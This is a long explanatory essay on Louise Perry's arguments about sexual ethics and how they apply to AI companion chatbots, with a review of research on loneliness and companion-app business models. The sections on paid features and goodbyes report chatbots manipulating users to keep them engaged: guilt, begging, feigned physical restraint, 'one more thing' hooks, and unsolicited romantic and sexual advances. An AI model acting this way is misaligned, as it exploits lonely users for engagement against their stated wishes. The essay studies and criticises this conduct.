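# Louise Perry and the case against AI girlfriends and companion chatbots

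## Louise Perry and what she has said about AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, confidant or partner. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose alone, and Science Friday's *What Does It Mean To Have A Chatbot Companion?* (2025) covers products designed to give emotional and social support. An AI girlfriend is an AI companion that plays a female romantic or sexual partner. The best-known companion app, Replika, came from the San Francisco company Luka in 2017. Luka's co-founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier trained a chatbot on the text messages of a friend, Roman Mazurenko, who died in 2015. Replika's users make up a character to confide in, flirt with or ask for advice, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Cuddling up to the computer*. Its forerunners include SimSimi, from 2002, and Boyfriend Maker, from 2012, both listed by the Institute of Network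 Cultures (2026). The Institute adds that many people quickly took up ChatGPT as a virtual companion after its release in November 2022, so whether a chatbot counts as a companion depends partly on how people use it.

Critics say that AI companions exploit loneliness, that they replace reciprocal relationships (those in which each party has needs and can refuse, make demands or leave) with compliant simulations, and that commercial incentives drive companies to do both. The British journalist Louise Perry has spent years arguing that sexual freedom has served people badly, and women worst of all, so she seems an obvious person to make this case. But she published her book, *The Case Against the Sexual Revolution*, some months before ChatGPT came out, and much of what a reader might expect her to think about AI girlfriends is inferred from her views on pornography, prostitution and marriage.

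### Perry's career

Perry studied anthropology at SOAS, University of London. As a student she thought hookup culture and pornography were fine for consenting adults. *‘The Case Against the Sexual Revolution’*, an interview with her in The Christian Science Monitor, links her change of mind to her work at a rape crisis centre, where she began to question the teaching that "rape is about power, not sex". If the motive is sometimes sexual desire, feminists have reason to study what men want and what feeds or restrains it, and Perry took up that subject.

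She also helps to run We Can't Consent To This, which campaigns against the "rough sex" defence, in which a man on trial for killing a woman claims that she agreed to the violence. The only person who could contradict him is dead. Perry's work on such cases probably influenced her chapter "Consent Is Not Enough".

The book came out in 2022 and became a bestseller in Britain. The Free Press' *How to Find Love in 2025* quotes a line from a 2022 essay by Perry that sums up the book's thesis: the sexual revolution is also "a story about the triumph of the playboy". Perry had columns at the *New Statesman* and the *Daily Mail* when Inez Stepman interviewed her that October for Independent Women's Forum's *Louise Perry on the Consequences of the Sexual Revolution* (2022). The Australian interviewer John Anderson later introduced her as a columnist for the website UnHerd. In February 2023 she started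 *Maiden Mother Matriarch*, a podcast of long interviews.

She became a Christian some time after writing the book. In 2025 she told the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, that the social effects of Christian teaching, especially on monogamy, had helped persuade her. The book relies on evolutionary psychology and the consequences of sexual norms, so readers can assess its premises without sharing her faith.

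### The premises that bear on chatbots

Perry holds that men and women differ on average in psychology as well as in strength, and that evolution explains part of the difference. The most relevant difference for AI girlfriends is in sociosexuality, psychologists' term for willingness to have sex without commitment, which is higher on average in men. As evidence, Perry cites the different sexual habits of gay men and lesbians, who don't have to compromise with the other sex, and the difference between the sexes in how often they pay for sex. Gaby Hinsliff, reviewing the book in the *New Statesman*, thought that Perry gave too much weight to biology and neglected the social causes that psychologists such as Cordelia Fine have stressed.

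That dispute matters less for chatbots than it might. If more men than women want sex without commitment, a company that sells AI girlfriends has a market, whether the desire comes from genes or upbringing. But the premise has little bearing on a widow or a teenager who talks to a chatbot as a friend.

Perry uses the term "sexual disenchantment" for the idea that sex has no special meaning beyond what the people involved choose to give it. She thinks hardly anyone lives as though this were true. In a conversation with Seen & Unseen, a Christian commentary magazine, she argued that on the disenchanted view rape would be just a form of theft, and that neither our instincts nor our laws treat it that way.

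This is a good argument against the simplest version of disenchantment. A defender could still reply that rape is far worse than theft because of what it does to a person's body and sense of safety, whether or not sex has a meaning of its own. Even if Perry is right, her example concerns a wrong that one person does to another. A man who acts out a sexual relationship with software has no other person to wrong, so she would need a further premise to show that he does harm.

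Part of the case against AI companions comes from Perry's chapter on pornography, where she argues that consent can mask harm to both performers and viewers. On performers, she told an Oxford Union debate in February 2022 that suicide rates in the industry were high, and she questioned how informed the consent of very young adults could be. In the book, she describes cases in which sites such as Pornhub hosted videos of sexual abuse. On viewers, she borrows David Courtwright's term "limbic capitalism" for businesses that profit by working on basic impulses. She observes that people who use pornography sites often have mixed feelings about doing so, as one would expect if the product appeals to an urge they do not endorse. She also notes that erectile dysfunction and pornography use rose over the same period, though this is weak evidence that one caused the other.

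The half of this argument about performers mostly doesn't apply to an AI girlfriend, because no young woman has to undress for the camera, at least where the character is invented and the exchange is text. That leaves mostly the point about limbic capitalism, and the loss weakens the argument more than it may seem. mypodcastdata's *Maiden Mother Matriarch with Louise Perry*, an archive of the podcast's show notes, includes a question that a listener called Martin put to her in November 2023. He had been trying to talk his male friends out of pornography. He found that limbic capitalism was "an amusing diversion" and that it worked better to tell them they had a responsibility to stop exploiting vulnerable young women.

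Her chapter on prostitution, "People Are Not Products", is also hard to apply to AI girlfriends. Perry argues that societies have historically dealt with men's greater appetite for casual sex by keeping a separate class of women to meet it. An AI girlfriend is software, so selling it doesn't turn a woman into a product. Someone could accept everything in the chapter and still welcome the software, reasoning that each customer it satisfies is one fewer for a brothel.

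In the last chapter, "Marriage Is Good", however, Perry argues that monogamy "tames" men, because a man who wants sex has to become respectful to get it. By that reasoning, an AI girlfriend that never refuses would spare him the effort, and women looking for husbands would have a worse set of men to choose from. This is the book's most direct support for the charge that AI girlfriends replace something valuable, but it extends an argument Perry made about marriage. It also assumes that men would use chatbots instead of courting women, rather than doing both, which she had no occasion to test.

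### The record since 2023

Perry has little on record about AI companions. No column by her about Replika or AI girlfriends has been found. She comes closest to the subject on her podcast, but the published notes mostly list the topics discussed, not her opinions.

The closest of them, and the earliest, is from 19 March 2023, when her guest was the evolutionary psychologist Diana Fleischman. The first topic in the notes is "the effect that sex robots will have on the dating market". Unlike a chatbot, a sex robot has a body, but both raise the same problem of what happens to courtship when men have an artificial alternative. Perry's wording assumes there will be an effect but doesn't specify its direction. It also focuses on other people who are dating, rather than on whether the robot's owner is lonely.

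Three weeks later she spoke to Mia Döring, a psychotherapist who had left the sex trade. According to the notes in mypodcastdata, they discussed why it would be better to talk about "mutuality" than about "consent". The notes don't mention machines. But if mutuality means that each party has something at stake and takes account of the other, it is the test an AI companion most plainly fails. A user can consent to a chatbot, but it is much harder to see how the relationship could be mutual if, as is usually assumed, the software wants nothing for itself. If Perry does prefer mutuality as a standard, it would give her a stronger argument against AI girlfriends than anything in the book's chapter on consent.

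In September 2023 she and Aaron Sibarium, a reporter at the *Washington Free Beacon*, devoted a podcast episode to sexual disenchantment. Later discussions of technology on the podcast often concern young people. In January 2024 she interviewed the actress Sophie Windsor about getting screens out of schools and restricting children's access to online pornography. An episode with the psychologist Jean Twenge, "Don't Give Kids Smartphones!", came out on 30 November 2025, according to the directory podm8.

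Perry gives a view of her own in the notes to a February 2026 episode with the writer Freya India. She writes that anxiety among teenage girls is old, but "the role of technology" in it is new. She then summarises India's argument that girls end up "packaging themselves into personal brands", which applies the complaint about people as products to a new setting. Perry is therefore willing to blame a commercial technology for unhappiness, but that technology is social media, where the girls are dealing with other people.

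Play Podcasts' page for *Maiden Mother Matriarch with Louise Perry* lists the episodes from January to mid-May 2026. Their subjects include falling birth rates, embryo screening, assisted dying and the manosphere (the loose network of websites and influencers who address men about women), but none has AI companions in its title or description. In June 2026 Ross Douthat interviewed Perry for his *New York Times* podcast, *Interesting Times*. The paper headlined the interview "Is It Time for a New Sexual Revolution?", and the video version was titled "How the Sexual Revolution Brought Us Tradwives" (a tradwife is a woman who takes up, and often advertises, the life of a traditional housewife). The subject is close to AI girlfriends, but neither title gives grounds for counting the interview as a statement about them.

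### AI that introduces people

One episode of *Maiden Mother Matriarch* has AI in its title, but it is about matchmaking rather than AI companions. In *Could A.I. find you a spouse?* (episode 176, 14 December 2025), Perry addresses listeners who want to marry but haven't found the right person through apps, church or friends. She writes that matchmaking is "a difficult coordination problem". Two people who would suit each other may never meet, neither can identify the other from a distance, and they have to choose each other at about the same time.

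Her guest was Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico and chief science adviser to a dating platform. According to Perry's notes, the platform claims to match people by using AI to analyze large amounts of data, including IQ tests, personality tests, age and socioeconomic status.

If matchmaking software works, the user ends up with another person, who can say no, ask for things and walk out, and the software is no longer needed once the two have met. An AI companion takes that person's place for as long as the user keeps talking to it. Someone could consistently be enthusiastic about the matchmaker and appalled by the companion, because wanting people to marry may be the reason for both reactions.

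Hosting Miller doesn't mean Perry agrees with him. In her notes, she attributes the confidence in data to him, writing that "Geoffrey believes" this approach brings happy couples together. Earlier that year she had interviewed Christiana Maxion, a professional matchmaker who works by intuition. The notes to an April 2023 episode carried an advertisement for Keeper, a matchmaking service that uses AI, but a paid advertisement is weak evidence of Perry's own views.

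In the book, Perry advised young women to avoid dating apps. But in August 2023 she and her husband discussed the podcast's first matchmaking event for listeners, so her objection to the apps is probably not that a third party makes the introduction. If she is hostile to AI girlfriends, that isn't necessarily because she wants to keep machines out of courtship.

### Which charges are hers

Of the arguments against AI companions, Perry comes closest to making the one about commercial incentives. She explicitly argues that the pornography business profits from an impulse its customers would often prefer to resist. To apply this argument to AI companions, a critic would only need to show that their makers earn money in a similar way. That can be judged from their subscriptions and product design, without relying on Perry's view of sex.

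Perry's premises alone don't establish the charge of replacement. Her argument about marriage gives a reason to mind if men stop courting women, but the claim that chatbots cause them to stop needs evidence about what users do. Her published remark on sex robots shows that she has considered the possibility, but not what she concluded.

Loneliness is the concern furthest from her published arguments. Her book criticizes the playboy, who gets what he wants and leaves a woman worse off, and he has little in common with someone who talks to Replika because nobody else is around in the evening. The listeners she addresses in Maiden Mother Matriarch are a closer match, because they want a spouse and cannot find one. She treats that wish as reasonable and does not blame them for failing. Sympathy for lonely people might lead her to condemn a company that sells them an imitation relationship, or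 to hesitate before taking away something that gets them through the week, depending on whether the imitation leaves them lonelier.

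## Loneliness and the replacement of human relationships

The argument that AI companions make lonely people lonelier begins with someone who tries a chatbot and feels better. The chatbot is available at any hour and never refuses to talk. A friend may be busy or in a bad mood, and expects to be listened to in return, so after some months with the chatbot, spending time with friends seems to take more effort than it used to. The lonely person seeks them out less and gets out of practice, which makes company harder still and the chatbot more attractive.

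These are all empirical claims, and any of them could be false. Critics argue that AI companions substitute for human relationships, meaning that people spend less time or effort on those relationships because they use a companion. A chatbot could instead supplement human relationships, by leaving them intact or helping a person form them. For example, a user might feel better after an hour with Replika and then find the courage to call someone.

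Even if every step of the argument is true, the conclusion that something has gone wrong needs a premise about value. Suppose a man drops his friends for a chatbot and stays as cheerful as before. Anyone who cares only about how he feels has no reason to object. A critic who still objects must think that reciprocal relationships are worth having for some reason beyond how they make him feel, and no survey can settle whether that is true.

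The evidence for the middle steps is thin. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a chatbot's constant availability could make the give and take of human relationships seem unrewarding. The nearest thing to a test is a survey of young Americans with partners, which LeoDex's *Half of Young Adults Hide AI Romantic Companion Use From Partners* summarises. Among frequent users of AI romantic companions, 68% found it easier to talk about their feelings to the AI than to other people, and 60% wished their partners behaved more like it. This could be because chatbots spoil people for human partners, or because people with disappointing partners turn to chatbots.

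The claim about lost practice has even less evidence to support it. The trials described below last four weeks at most, which is too short for an adult to forget how to hold a conversation. The claim is more plausible for a fifteen-year-old who hasn't yet learned how.

### Are young men the most exposed?

Critics who worry that AI companions will replace human relationships often use a young man as their example. If Perry is right about what men want, young men are the obvious customers for AI girlfriends. Calling them "exposed" could mean that they use AI companions more, that they are lonelier to begin with, or that the same amount of use harms them more.

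Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend on what counts as use. Before an experiment for the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 adults, a sample representative of the British census. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most turned to general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only 5% to a product designed for companionship. In the United States, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) put the share at 27% of adult internet users over six months.

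Romantic use is less common, though not rare. In a survey of American adults for a 2025 report by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, nearly 19% had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner, as had over a quarter of those aged 18 to 29, according to PsyPost's *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health*. Younger people were also more likely to use AI companions in the British data, where the odds of use fell by about 2% with each year of age.

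The largest survey covers only people aged 15 to 22. Gallup questioned more than 16,000 of them in 16 countries, as Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who had were lonelier. But around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% had all used AI companions, at least three quarters of companion users must have had a friend of this kind. A complete lack of friends therefore usually isn't what makes them lonelier than their peers.

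Young men are more likely than young women to view AI-generated pornography, but the gap is much smaller for romantic conversation with AI. Content Engine's *Virtual Valentines?* reports that 27% of young men and 12% of young women in the 2025 Wheatley survey had viewed AI-generated pornography. LeoDex's figures come from the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, which surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. About 15% regularly chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. Men did so slightly more than women, and LeoDex puts the share among the women at over 10%.

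Zhang and colleagues recruited 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Their average age was 30, 48% were men and 47% women, and 59% had a romantic partner. They came from an online panel that pays people to answer surveys, so the nearly even split between men and women may partly reflect who joins such panels. Men did score somewhat higher on companionship use a year later. Teenage use may also tilt towards males. The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, a survey of nearly 2,850 people aged 13 to 17, identifies boys and daily users as the groups that may need support with personal and emotional uses of AI.

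Young people use AI companions more than older people do, and young men probably use them somewhat more than young women. Young men may also start out lonelier. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School counts them among the loneliest groups, along with the elderly, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. But there is no evidence that the same use harms them more. The number of friends a user has seems to matter more. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with small social networks who go to AI companions for emotional support, and a woman can have a small social network as easily as a man. An argument that concerns only young men with AI girlfriends therefore leaves out a large share of the people it should cover.

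### What the trials found

Users often report that AI companions help them. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of students who used Replika, 3% said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. If even a few of them are right, critics have to weigh that benefit. But the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have got through the same period without Replika. The students were also lonelier than average, and most people who found the app useless would have stopped using it before the survey.

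A randomised trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance, avoids this problem. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports several. In one, each person spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot or another person, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the person. The effect sizes were 0.25 and 0.24 (the change divided by the spread of scores, where 0.2 is conventionally small). YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

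This is good evidence that a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while, but weaker evidence that a chatbot is as good as a person. The two groups had only 54 and 46 members. The person was a stranger from the same online marketplace for paid tasks, and few people hope to cure their loneliness by typing to a stranger for 15 minutes.

Another of the trials shows that chatbots don't relieve loneliness merely by giving people something to do. The researchers gave each of 1,381 people a caring companion, a businesslike assistant or a program that could do little more than grammar and arithmetic. The companion reduced loneliness with an effect size of 0.30, against 0.07 for the assistant. The companion's users also felt more "heard" (71 points out of 100 against 25), which accounted for much of the difference.

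De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial, which 922 people completed. Those who talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day were less lonely after each session than before it, with an effect size of 0.20. After their sessions, they were also significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. But the control group, which only answered a daily questionnaire, became less lonely over the week at about the same rate, so there was little sign that the relief from each conversation built up.

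The longer trials are less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships, though a trial of that size could easily miss a modest effect. Participants who thought of the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their interactions with family and friends, and these tended to be the people who most wanted company.

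Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for 28 days. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text or one of two voices with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. But every group used a chatbot, so both changes could be due to the season or the holidays.

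Critics are most likely to cite the finding that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier (a regression coefficient of 0.03) and socialised less (−0.05), even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. This finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Someone having a bad month might well have talked for longer.

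The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing companionship itself. They adjusted the internal workings of a language model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the colder ones, though this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had made no discernible difference to emotional health, or to a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero).

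People had nonetheless become attached. Those given the warmer versions scored about 6 points higher out of 100 both on sadness when conversations ended and on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. Across the whole trial, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. This is some of the best evidence for the critics because it shows demand growing without any matching benefit, though it doesn't show that anyone gave up a friend.

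Both four-week trials also randomised the topic of conversation, with similar results. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed personal and emotional matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed British politics. In Fang and colleagues' trial, personal conversation left people slightly lonelier than free conversation did. These effects are tiny, but if confiding in a chatbot worked like confiding in a good friend, one would expect personal conversation to leave people better off.

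*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The peers had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

### Relief now and substitution later

Two studies followed people for about a year, and both had less encouraging results than the trials. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that there were four rounds of questions and that 26% to 30% of people in each round had used chatbots socially. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one round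 tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who had increased their use tended to feel more isolated in the round after that.

That looks like the vicious circle in the argument, but Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

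Zhang and colleagues surveyed their Character.AI users again after an average of 12 months, and 439 of the original 1,182 responded. Those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Users one standard deviation above average in intensity reported 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time. The indirect link between chatbot use and well-being through in-person time was much smaller, at about 0.02.

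This is the most direct evidence of substitution, but it has a serious gap. The researchers asked about time in company only in the second survey, so they cannot say whether it had fallen. Heavy users may have withdrawn from their friends, or they may have seen little of anyone all along and used the chatbot more for that reason. About a quarter of the users (108 of the 439) had given up chatbots by the second survey, though heavier users were more likely to continue.

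The same difficulty affects every correlation between AI companions and loneliness, including Gallup's. Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as depression or a move to a new city, may do both. Following people over time helps because it shows which change came first, but a person whose life is getting worse may start using a chatbot before feeling the full effect. Folk and Dunn found that people felt less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more, so breakups probably don't explain the pattern.

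The trials and the year-long studies could both be right. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt minutes after a conversation, while substitution concerns how people spend their evenings over months. Something can relieve a feeling without removing its cause. The psychologist Paul Bloom regards loneliness as a signal that pushes people to seek company, and on that view, relieving it could itself keep someone at home.

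Gault reports that six in ten of the young people in the Gallup survey often or always scrolled through online content when lonely, and that those who scrolled rated it about as helpful as others rated seeing someone in person. Yet people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often. How helpful something seems at the time may be a poor guide to whether it makes a person less lonely in general.

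The trials may also have missed substitution because ten minutes of chatbot use a day is too little to displace time with friends, and most participants had not sought out a companion. In Fang and colleagues' sample, 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. The critics are concerned with people who choose to talk for hours, sometimes to products whose makers have reasons to prolong the conversation. No trial has assigned anyone to do that for a year, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't allow it. A more practical experiment would recruit heavy users of AI companions, ask a random half to stop for some months, and count how often each half sees other people.

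### The value of reciprocity

If such an experiment found that heavy users do see less of other people but feel no worse, the critic would have to rely on the value of reciprocity.

One version of this argument about reciprocity is partly empirical. Zhang and colleagues point out that human relationships involve mutual investment and shared experience, and that researchers have consistently linked them to better health and well-being. In this version, reciprocity matters because it benefits people, so a chatbot that benefited them as much would answer the objection.

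The other version doesn't depend on results. People value friendship partly because a friend who has other options chooses to stay, and a chatbot can't make that choice because it can't leave. Its users may feel heard, as the participants in De Freitas and colleagues' trial did, but they presumably wanted someone to hear them, and the feeling matters to them largely as a sign that someone has.

This seems right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than critics need. People value many things that give nothing back, such as novels and long walks, and they don't think reading a novel for half an hour insults their friends. The argument counts against a life in which AI companions have replaced everyone else, but not against using a chatbot in a life that also includes people. Nor does it show that someone with no friends would be better off without a chatbot.

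Zhang and colleagues add that when somebody gives a chatbot time that would have gone to a partner, relative or friend, the other person loses company too. This partly answers the objection that a man alone with software wrongs nobody, because he may have a wife or child with some claim on his time. Casual friends have no particular claim on it. The complaint is therefore strongest against users who already have partners, like those in *Secret Soulmates*, and weakest against the lonely person with whom the argument began.

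## How companion apps make money

Most companion apps are free to download. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and sometimes advertising. A subscriber brings in revenue for as long as he stays, so the company loses the same amount whether he cancels because he is bored or because he has met someone. If he joined because he was lonely, the company earns more when the app eases his loneliness without ending it.

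App Pricing Lab, which tracks what apps charge in Apple's store, listed an annual subscription to Luka's Replika at $69.99 in March 2026. A man who subscribes, finds friends and leaves within the year pays $69.99. If he stayed for five years at that price, he would pay $349.95, so Luka would receive $279.96 more, before Apple's commission. On the monthly plan, at $14.99, the difference between one year and five would be $719.52. Luka also sells some annual plans for $49.99, and Replika's page in Apple's Canadian App Store lists more expensive options, Ultra and Platinum, at 114.99 and 123.99 Canadian dollars.

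Every subscription business wants to keep its customers, and usually nobody minds. But someone who is no longer lonely has less use for a companion, whereas a gym member who gets fit still has a reason to go to the gym. Dating apps have the same problem as companion apps, since a couple who meet through one will probably both delete it. A happy customer might recommend Replika after he leaves, but he would have to bring in four people who each stayed a year to make up the loss.

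A flat subscription fee gives Luka less incentive to prolong conversations than critics suggest. Luka earns nothing extra when a subscriber talks for three hours instead of one, and the additional messages cost money to generate. Long conversations increase revenue only indirectly, because heavy users are presumably slower to cancel. Advertising revenue, by contrast, rises directly with time spent in the app.

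### The argument of *Cruel companionship*

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) call this conflict of interest the "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which developers can profit from prolonging the loneliness they promise to relieve. The title adapts "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for attachment to something that promises happiness but gets in the way of it. The article is theoretical and uses Berlant's idea to interpret business models, advertisements and other researchers' studies, without collecting new data on users.

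They describe three ways in which a companion app can be cruel. It encourages an attachment that makes the user want to come back. It gives the developer complete control over a relationship in which only the user can get hurt. And it may replace human relationships, so that the user loses the skills those relationships require. The evidence for this last claim is thin, as the studies of substitution showed. The point about control doesn't depend on any finding about loneliness, and Replika's history supports it.

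Muldoon and Parke concede that a company can also make money by offering something users value, and that not every user comes to harm. Their argument therefore shows that companies have an opportunity and a motive to profit from loneliness, but not that they act on it. Muldoon and Parke also expect the motive to grow, citing an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions and could earn five times as much with the advertising methods of social media.

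Their strongest evidence of intent is Luka's marketing of Replika. They reproduce advertisements from 2022 and 2025, and say Luka has explicitly targeted lonely men and people who suffered childhood trauma. But a company that believed its product helped lonely people would advertise to them too, so the advertisements don't settle whether Luka is exploiting them.

Muldoon and Parke also object that companies portray AI girlfriends as nurturing, always available and averse to conflict, and sell more intimacy at each higher price. Perry similarly objects to treating people as products, though here the product is a stereotype of a woman.

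### What users pay for

According to Replika's help page, subscribers to its Pro plan can set the relationship to "Romantic Partner" and see "unblurred messages and photos", including romantic selfies. Users also earn coins and gems as they rise through the app's levels, and can buy more gems for $0.99 to $19.99.

Charging for a romantic mode is no more sinister than charging for any other feature, and an adult can decide whether it is worth the money. Blurring a message is harder to defend because, unlike a price list, it suggests that the user's companion has already sent him something personal and that he must pay to read it. Muldoon and Parke describe a similar practice in which users received locked voice messages and a note remarking how intimate it felt to send one.

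Some chatbots have also pushed romance on people who didn't want it. The philosopher Kathleen Stock tried the free version of Replika for UnHerd in March 2023. Within five minutes her chatbot, Kai, was offering her selfies for a price and claiming a "strong physical connection". It kept bringing the subject up after she refused, and every night it updated a diary about how loved she made it feel. A study that Muldoon and Parke cite found roughly 800 reports of unsolicited sexual content among Replika's reviews on Google Play, some from users who had told the chatbot to stop. People with a grievance are more likely to write reviews, so we can't tell from this number how common the problem was. But the reports weaken the defence that users chose this content.

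Chow (2023) warned in *Why People Are Confessing Their Love For AI Chatbots* that chatbots' declarations of love could leave users open to emotional manipulation. These declarations cost the company almost nothing to produce, but cancelling a subscription feels like hurting someone to a user who half believes them.

Luka presents Replika differently. In its June 2026 description in the Apple App Store, Luka says that the right AI "doesn't keep you in" and promises that Replika will nudge people to call a friend, take up a hobby or go for a walk. If this works, it answers much of the criticism, but the description gives no figures on how often Replika makes such suggestions or whether anyone follows them. The same update added "proactive check-ins", in which Replika contacts users without waiting for them to open the app. These could help someone having a bad week, and they are also a good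 way to bring back customers who were losing interest.

### When users say goodbye

The most detailed evidence of manipulation concerns what happens when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. In three sets of conversations, they did so between 11% and 23% of the time, and more often after long exchanges. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025) that a goodbye is a voluntary signal that the user is about to go, which an app that earns money from engagement is "tempted to leverage".

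The researchers then said goodbye 200 times to each of six apps and classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, tempted the user to stay or ignored the goodbye. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

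OpenAI's model GPT-4o simulated the users in these conversations, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", and each conversation lasted only four exchanges before the goodbye. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"), which a human friend might well say. The chatbot pretended to restrain the user physically in 13% of the manipulative replies, which is still about one in twenty of all the goodbyes to the five apps other than Flourish.

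De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with one of six randomly chosen messages, and each person could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

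| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did. The promise of one more thing worked best, raising the average number of further messages from 0.2 to 3.6. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Curiosity explained much of its effect, while the pushier replies provoked anger, and some people wrote back to object. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. In three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

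Almost anyone who hears that a companion has one more thing to say will ask what it is, but those who asked left in under two minutes on average. The experiments don't show that such messages keep people subscribed for longer or make anyone lonelier.

Customers resent manipulation, which gives companies their own reason to avoid it. The last column of the table shows this for begging and grabbing. But the "one more thing" reply kept people longest without making them more likely to want to quit, so concern for its reputation would not stop a company from using it.

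Somebody at Luka must have decided to blur the selfies, but it isn't clear that anyone designed these replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they come from developers' instructions, from training that rewards engagement or from some side effect of training, and whether the designers even know about them. On Character.AI, users create the characters, so one who writes a possessive boyfriend will get possessive goodbyes. A company that keeps whichever version of its chatbot holds people longest could also end up with a manipulative one without anyone asking for it. Flourish's record shows that an app can avoid the problem.

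### Replika's change of 2023

In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika. Users who had spent months or years with a romantic partner found that it now rejected their advances. Travis Butterworth, a leather shop owner in Denver who regarded his chatbot, Lily Rose, as his wife, called her "a shell of her former self", UnHerd reported. Some users were so distressed that moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted suicide prevention information. In late March Luka restored the old version, but only for users who had joined before February.

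Luka could change every companion's personality overnight and then decide which users could have the old one back. Human partners can also change or lose interest, but no outside company has this power over them. Muldoon and Parke describe this kind of control, and Luka didn't need ill will to use it. Butterworth was happy with the restoration, but what he considered his marriage still depended on Luka's next decision.

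The episode also complicates the argument from incentives. If Luka had cared only about keeping subscribers, it would probably not have withdrawn a feature they were paying for. Other pressures can evidently outweigh subscription revenue, at least for a few weeks. Users had some power too, because their complaints led Luka to restore the feature.

### OpenAI's plan for erotica

OpenAI's experience suggests these other pressures are stronger for a large company. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025) that Altman stood by the plan when critics attacked it. OpenAI first promised the feature for December, then for early 2026. It then postponed the feature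 again, saying it had more important upgrades to work on, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*.

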